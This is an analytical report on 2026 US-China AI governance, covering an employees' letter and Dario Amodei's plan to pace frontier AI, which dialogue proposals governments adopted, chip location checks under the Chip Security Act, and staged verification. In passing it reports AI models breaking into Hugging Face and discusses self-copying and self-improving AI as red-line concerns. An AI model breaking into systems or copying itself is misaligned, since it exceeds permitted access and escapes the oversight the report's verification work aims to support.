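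### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The number of signatories later reached 1,386, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argue that governments and companies may need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet.

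The request resembles the Venice signatories' plan, made 22 months earlier, to fund verification research. Both groups wanted to prepare the methods first and let governments decide later how to use them. But the Venice signatories wanted to check developers' safety claims and declared training runs, while the employees wanted to be able to control the speed of AI research that AI systems increasingly do.

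The employees' statement builds on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases" and mentions no scientific dialogue. Some signatories knew the scientists' ideas, since OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. But their own work was a more immediate source. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what models can do, commented that recent progress had been "a shock".

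Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and wrote a plan for carrying out its request. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

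In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- measures to pace the most advanced AI.

Some of this resembles earlier IDAIS proposals. The Oxford signatories wanted independent audits, and the Beijing signatories wanted to bar AI systems from improving themselves without human approval. An Anthropic researcher signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, so at least one person at the company knew the proposals well.

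Amodei's own account suggests other sources for his proposals. He cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, as a precedent for resident evaluators. In an essay from June, he had compared AI models to aircraft and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which include technical testing. He also writes that slowing AI would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Arguments for caution, including the first IDAIS statement, were widely available then, but by his account it took faster progress and a serious incident to persuade him.

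The companies reached the government quickly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September, the same month as Amodei's first essay, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei writes that the accord also encouraged steps similar to his evaluators. The Oxford signatories had asked for audits almost three years earlier, but the companies could negotiate directly with the president and secure mild terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises those terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

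The employees' wording also spread quickly. The New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter of 4 September whose signatories want "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development" and ask the companies to negotiate a joint framework that third parties can verify. The phrase appeared on the legislature's website less than six weeks after it appeared in a petition, and the match is closer than any between an IDAIS statement and an American official text.

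But the companies had less success in China, where their September push for a global agreement to slow AI development "did not go over well", according to NPR. Beijing had reason to be suspicious, because the leading American companies were proposing a slowdown while they were ahead, and Amodei wanted to keep the export controls on chips. Chinese officials could more easily consider the same idea if Chinese scientists had helped to write it, which gives the dialogues an advantage that the employees and Amodei lack. However, the dialogues' participants had not published a joint plan for pacing AI when the companies made theirs.

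### Which proposals governments took up

The ratings below are judgments based on the four tests for claims of influence. "Weak" means the order of events fits, but the wording is general or another source is more likely. "Modest" means the order of events fits and there is also a close match in substance or some sign of contact.

| Proposal | First statement from a dialogue | Nearest official act | Strength of the link |
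|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of advanced models | IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Biden's executive order, signed a day earlier | None; the official act came first |
| Independent audits of developers | IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Voluntary White House accord, September 2026 | Weak; the companies took part directly |
| Red lines and early-warning thresholds | IDAIS Beijing, March 2024, and Venice, September 2024 | Politburo call for risk-warning systems, April 2025 | Weak; modest for the Chinese association's launch document, which is not a government text |
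| Limits on AI that improves itself | IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | None known; Amodei's plan is a private proposal | None |
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Brookings–Tsinghua, described in April 2024 | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Modest; the United States had held this position since 2022 |
| Emergency agreements | IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Weak; older crisis lines are a likelier model |
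| Checks between states, including on chips | IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | None known between the United States and China | None |
| Compatible methods for testing models | Digital-economy dialogue, October 2025 | Exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected, November 2026 | Weak to modest; Bessent announced it to the dialogue's American convener |
| No cyberattacks on AI data centres | Digital-economy dialogue, October 2025 | None known | None |

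## Proposing a verification method before it works

Governments have not taken up any of the scientists' proposals for checks between states, and most of the methods those checks would need are unfinished. Should scientists propose a method now and hope that research catches up, or wait until engineers have shown that it works?

### The case for proposing early

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why timing matters in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He argued that policy tends to change during what he called a policy window, when officials recognise a problem, a worked-out solution is available and the politics are favourable at the same time. These windows close quickly, so officials usually choose from ideas that specialists developed earlier.

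The events of 2026 fit this account. Within about two months of the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel. American officials could model the channel on older crisis lines, but no tested method existed for checking a rival's training runs.

Harack and colleagues at Oxford estimated that such checks need a few years of serious work. Suppose they need three, and that a crisis large enough to open a window has a 20% chance of happening in any year (an invented figure). The chance of three years without one is

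$$0.8^3 \approx 51\%$$

Research that starts today would then have about an even chance of finishing before the first crisis, but waiting until after the crisis to start would almost certainly be too late.

A shared research programme also commits no one. A government can help design a monitoring device and still refuse to install it.

However, Kingdon also found that specialists tend to discard ideas they consider technically unworkable, so a method must be fairly well developed before a crisis for officials to use it.

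### The case for waiting

A verification method that fails in public can damage the cause it was meant to serve. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let investigators with a warrant decrypt them. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Many people already opposed the chip on privacy grounds, so the flaw wasn't the only reason it failed, but it gave them an easy argument. Opponents of an AI agreement would have a similar argument if its monitoring device were easily defeated.

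An early choice can also become fixed in law. American states were still adopting Biden's compute threshold in 2026, although developers had learned to do much more with less computing power.

The most serious danger is that negotiators make a concession in return for a promise that no one can yet verify. Suppose the United States sold China better chips in exchange for a promise to keep training runs below a limit. China would have the chips within months, but American inspectors might wait years for the verification method to work. If it never did, the United States could not take the chips back.

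These are mainly objections to relying on an unfinished method, not to studying one. But a proposal can move from research to law before anyone has settled whether it works, as nearly happened with chip location checks.

### Chip location checks, from papers to products

Location checks, which estimate where a chip is from how long it takes to reply to a signal, began as a research idea. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building security features into AI chips, partly to enforce export controls. Later that year the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a study of location checks in particular.

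Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. They said the technology to track chips already existed, but Nvidia had not publicly confirmed this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers, contained backdoors (hidden ways in). The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and cited the Clipper chip as a reason never to build them.

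Nvidia did build a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 to let customers prove which chips they had and where. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers in the region had to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the US Commerce Department uses the records in its audits.

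Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Outsiders had trouble finding out whether the method was ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Rep. Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Both statements come from interested parties, since a company that doesn't want a rule has a reason to call the technology immature and a bill's sponsor has a reason to call it ready.

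The most careful public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen conclude that location checks are feasible at a significant cost and would give investigators useful leads. They also think policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. They prefer a central system that signals each chip, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

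Voltgrid News, citing CSET, reports that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. The checks also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would pass every location test, which is why the United States needed a separate rule on remote access.

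### The state of the bills

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. By July the Senate's leaders on defence planned to add it to the annual defence bill with two others, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Those are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three.

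On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them to the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text. Both chambers still have to pass it, and it would then need the president's signature or a veto override.

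An earlier draft shows what the law might require. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Rep. Bill Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June, would require the Commerce Department to start assessing methods on the day the law took effect. The department would report to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 and finish it within a year. It could choose among audits, companies' own declarations and location signals, and set different requirements for different regions.

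This partly matches CSET's advice to let companies try different methods and to consider a single mandate only after a test period. But the draft's deadlines leave 60 days between the report and the proposed rule. If the department used the full 210 days, it would have little time to test what it had recommended.

The draft also ties the first rule to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. Commerce would look for improvements within two years and then have up to two more years to require them, so a better method might not become mandatory for four years. The draft would thus write an early choice of method into law, although it also schedules a review.

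The danger of making concessions in exchange for unproven checks appears even in the text. Commerce would have to provide any recommendations for loosening export rules on chips that carry the new mechanisms. If those mechanisms turned out to be easy to fool, the United States would have relaxed its controls for little in return.

Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version describes inspections as "periodic". This is a weakness because an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason.

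### Whether one-sided use spoiled a mutual check

Location checks support both sides of the argument over timing. Proposing them early probably helped get a product built, since Nvidia introduced its tool in the year the bill appeared and made it mandatory the day before its chief executive went before Congress. Smuggling investigations would also have pushed the company to act. No public failure has discredited the checks so far, but few outsiders have tried to defeat them at scale.

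Neither side of the argument gives much weight to who uses a method first. A Chinese inspector could in principle use location signals to confirm that American chips were where the United States had declared them, but the United States developed the idea to keep chips away from China. In July 2026, China denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

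China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published two principles for AI talks shortly before the September dialogue. The first was to separate real security threats from technological competition, and the second was that American rules must apply equally to American companies. Location checks in their present form fail the first because their purpose is to preserve an American lead. They fail the second because Huizenga's draft does not direct Commerce to apply them to chips inside the United States.

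A technology that one country develops for itself can sometimes be shared later. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices the Americans had developed to prevent the unauthorised detonation of their own nuclear weapons. But these locks protected whichever country installed them, while a location check on a Chinese data centre would mostly help the United States unless American data centres were checked too.

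The damage therefore seems real but limited. Beijing is unlikely to accept tracking that Nvidia runs and the US Commerce Department audits, however accurate it becomes. A system that both countries operated would have a better chance, especially if they published its design and it couldn't disable chips. It would also have to cover Chinese-made chips, which Nvidia's tool doesn't track. Chinese chips will matter more if Congress bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China.

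The suspicion doesn't appear to have spread to verification in general. Chinese scholars put their names to the joint verification paper almost 16 months after the regulator summoned Nvidia, though its abstract does not endorse location checks. Other methods may still need protection from the same suspicion. If the United States used network taps or power sensors to police Chinese customers before the two countries had studied them together, Chinese engineers would have good reason to see them as American surveillance too.

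### How much to ask of the official talks

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary from July 2026, Mark MacCarthy and the consultant Carl Schonander recommend that experts from both governments regularly exchange technical practice on testing models before release and making them more reliable. The talks would exclude export controls and would not aim at a treaty or even shared norms. Red lines might follow, but only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

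The two countries would act in parallel, each adopting a safety measure because it thought the measure worthwhile. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example. In their account, each government had its own reasons for the policy of human control, and the two negotiated when and how to announce it.

This approach largely avoids the verification problem. If Beijing tests its models for its own protection, Washington doesn't need to check whether Beijing has kept a bargain. The approach works much less well for a slowdown, which neither country wants to do alone, as the AI companies' employees argued in July.

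The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wanted the U.S. and Chinese governments to discuss a slowdown. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which it wrote just before the September talks, argues that researchers lack the time to keep AI under control, and that the two countries could give them that time by slowing development. The think tank does not think the countries need to trust each other first, because each has an interest in preventing a disaster that starts in the other.

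It proposed five results for the talks: an "AI red phone", a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a statement by the two presidents. The governments soon agreed to something like the red phone. They also set up a standing dialogue, but have not publicly given it the task of pacing AI. They do not appear to have published a definition of a genuine security threat or committed to sharing control research.

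MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase. They were right about the red lines, but the warning channel arrived within about two months.

None of the think tank's five results is a programme of verification research. Without one, its working group could agree on a slower pace and have no way to tell whether either country was keeping to it. The proposal on control research is better suited to the present, because the United States could publish its findings without waiting for China. If Chinese developers used them to make their models easier to control, Americans would benefit too.

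In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety. They judged it less difficult to cooperate on verification research and shared protocols than to build infrastructure together or jointly evaluate models. A method for measuring how much compute a training run used, for example, is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable.

They warn that engineers who design a check together may learn sensitive details about each other's hardware or security, and that a participant could plant a flaw in the design and use it later to fake compliance. To address the second problem, they suggest developing the system openly and paying outsiders who find flaws. This makes sabotage harder to hide but doesn't rule it out, since an intelligence agency that found a flaw might prefer to keep it secret.

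### Committing in stages

Governments could start work on verification now without relying on it too soon by committing in four stages. Each would need its own evidence.

| Stage | What the two countries do | Evidence they should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Agree on a claim to check and publish designs for checking it | The work would reveal little about either country's models, chips or security |
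| Test on harmless workloads | Monitor a model with public weights while both sides try to cheat | Engineers in each country can build the equipment and inspect all of it |
| Voluntary pilot | Install it at a few working data centres in each country | Known rates of detection and false alarms, including against unfamiliar tricks |
| Binding rule | Require it at every site the agreement covers | A year of pilots without leaked secrets, a way to settle disputes, and too few unaccounted-for chips to break the limit |

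The governments should set numerical standards for this evidence before they see the results. By the same arithmetic as for random inspections, if a monitor caught all of 59 hidden training runs, the two countries could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of similar attempts. They would learn much less about whether it could catch methods nobody had tried. New teams should therefore try to defeat the system in each round and be rewarded if they succeed.

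False alarms need a limit too. If a location system covered 100,000 chips and one in a thousand failed to respond on a given day because of repairs or network faults, inspectors would have 100 cases to resolve by the next morning. A pilot would show whether they could handle that many.

A voluntary pilot provides little evidence of whether a method catches cheats, because cheats don't volunteer. A cloud company that joins Nvidia's programme to keep its partner status probably isn't smuggling chips. The pilot would mainly measure costs, breakdowns and leaks, so testers would still have to simulate cheating after the equipment had moved into commercial buildings.

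A binding agreement should keep the limit separate from the method of checking it. For example, it could set a limit on training runs and let a technical committee replace a broken sensor without renegotiating that limit. If someone defeated the method, the countries would return it to testing and inspect more often in the meantime. This would reduce the risk that one public failure discredited the whole agreement.

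Four stages could take too long. A reluctant government could praise joint research for a decade without leaving the first stage, and AI is advancing so fast that even three years is a serious delay. Fixed dates for deciding whether to move to the next stage would make stalling visible, though they couldn't prevent it. In a crisis, governments could still shut down chips they could not check, a cruder and more expensive option.

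### Where the proposals stand

The main proposals have reached very different stages, and success at home doesn't predict success between rivals.

| Proposal | Furthest stage within a country or bloc | Stage between the United States and China | What would justify the next step between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of training runs | Binding rule in the EU | No exchange of declarations | A format that hides sites and schedules but leaves enough to check |
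| Chip location checks | Company mandate announced; US bill pending | No joint work known | A system both countries run, which also covers Chinese-made chips |
| Checks on what chips are doing | Laboratory tests and early pilots | Joint research, with one paper | A small test that engineers from both countries try to defeat |
| Red-line tests | Voluntary testing by companies and government institutes | An expected exchange of testing practices | The same result when both countries run the same test on the same public model |
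| Incident line | Some mandatory incident reporting | Political commitment without published procedures | An exercise based on a past incident |

The gap is largest for registration. Whether a rival can confirm that the declarations are true depends on progress with chip checks, not on more experience with domestic registers.

Self-copying, on which Chinese and British researchers reached nearly opposite conclusions, would be a sensible place to start with red-line tests. American and Chinese teams could agree on one task, run it on the same open-weight model and compare every step. If they still disagreed about the score, they would know the test was not ready to use on a secret model.

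The incident line skipped the research and testing stages, which was reasonable because a warning channel needs no new science. It still needs a practice run before an emergency, and this should be the easiest test on the list to arrange.
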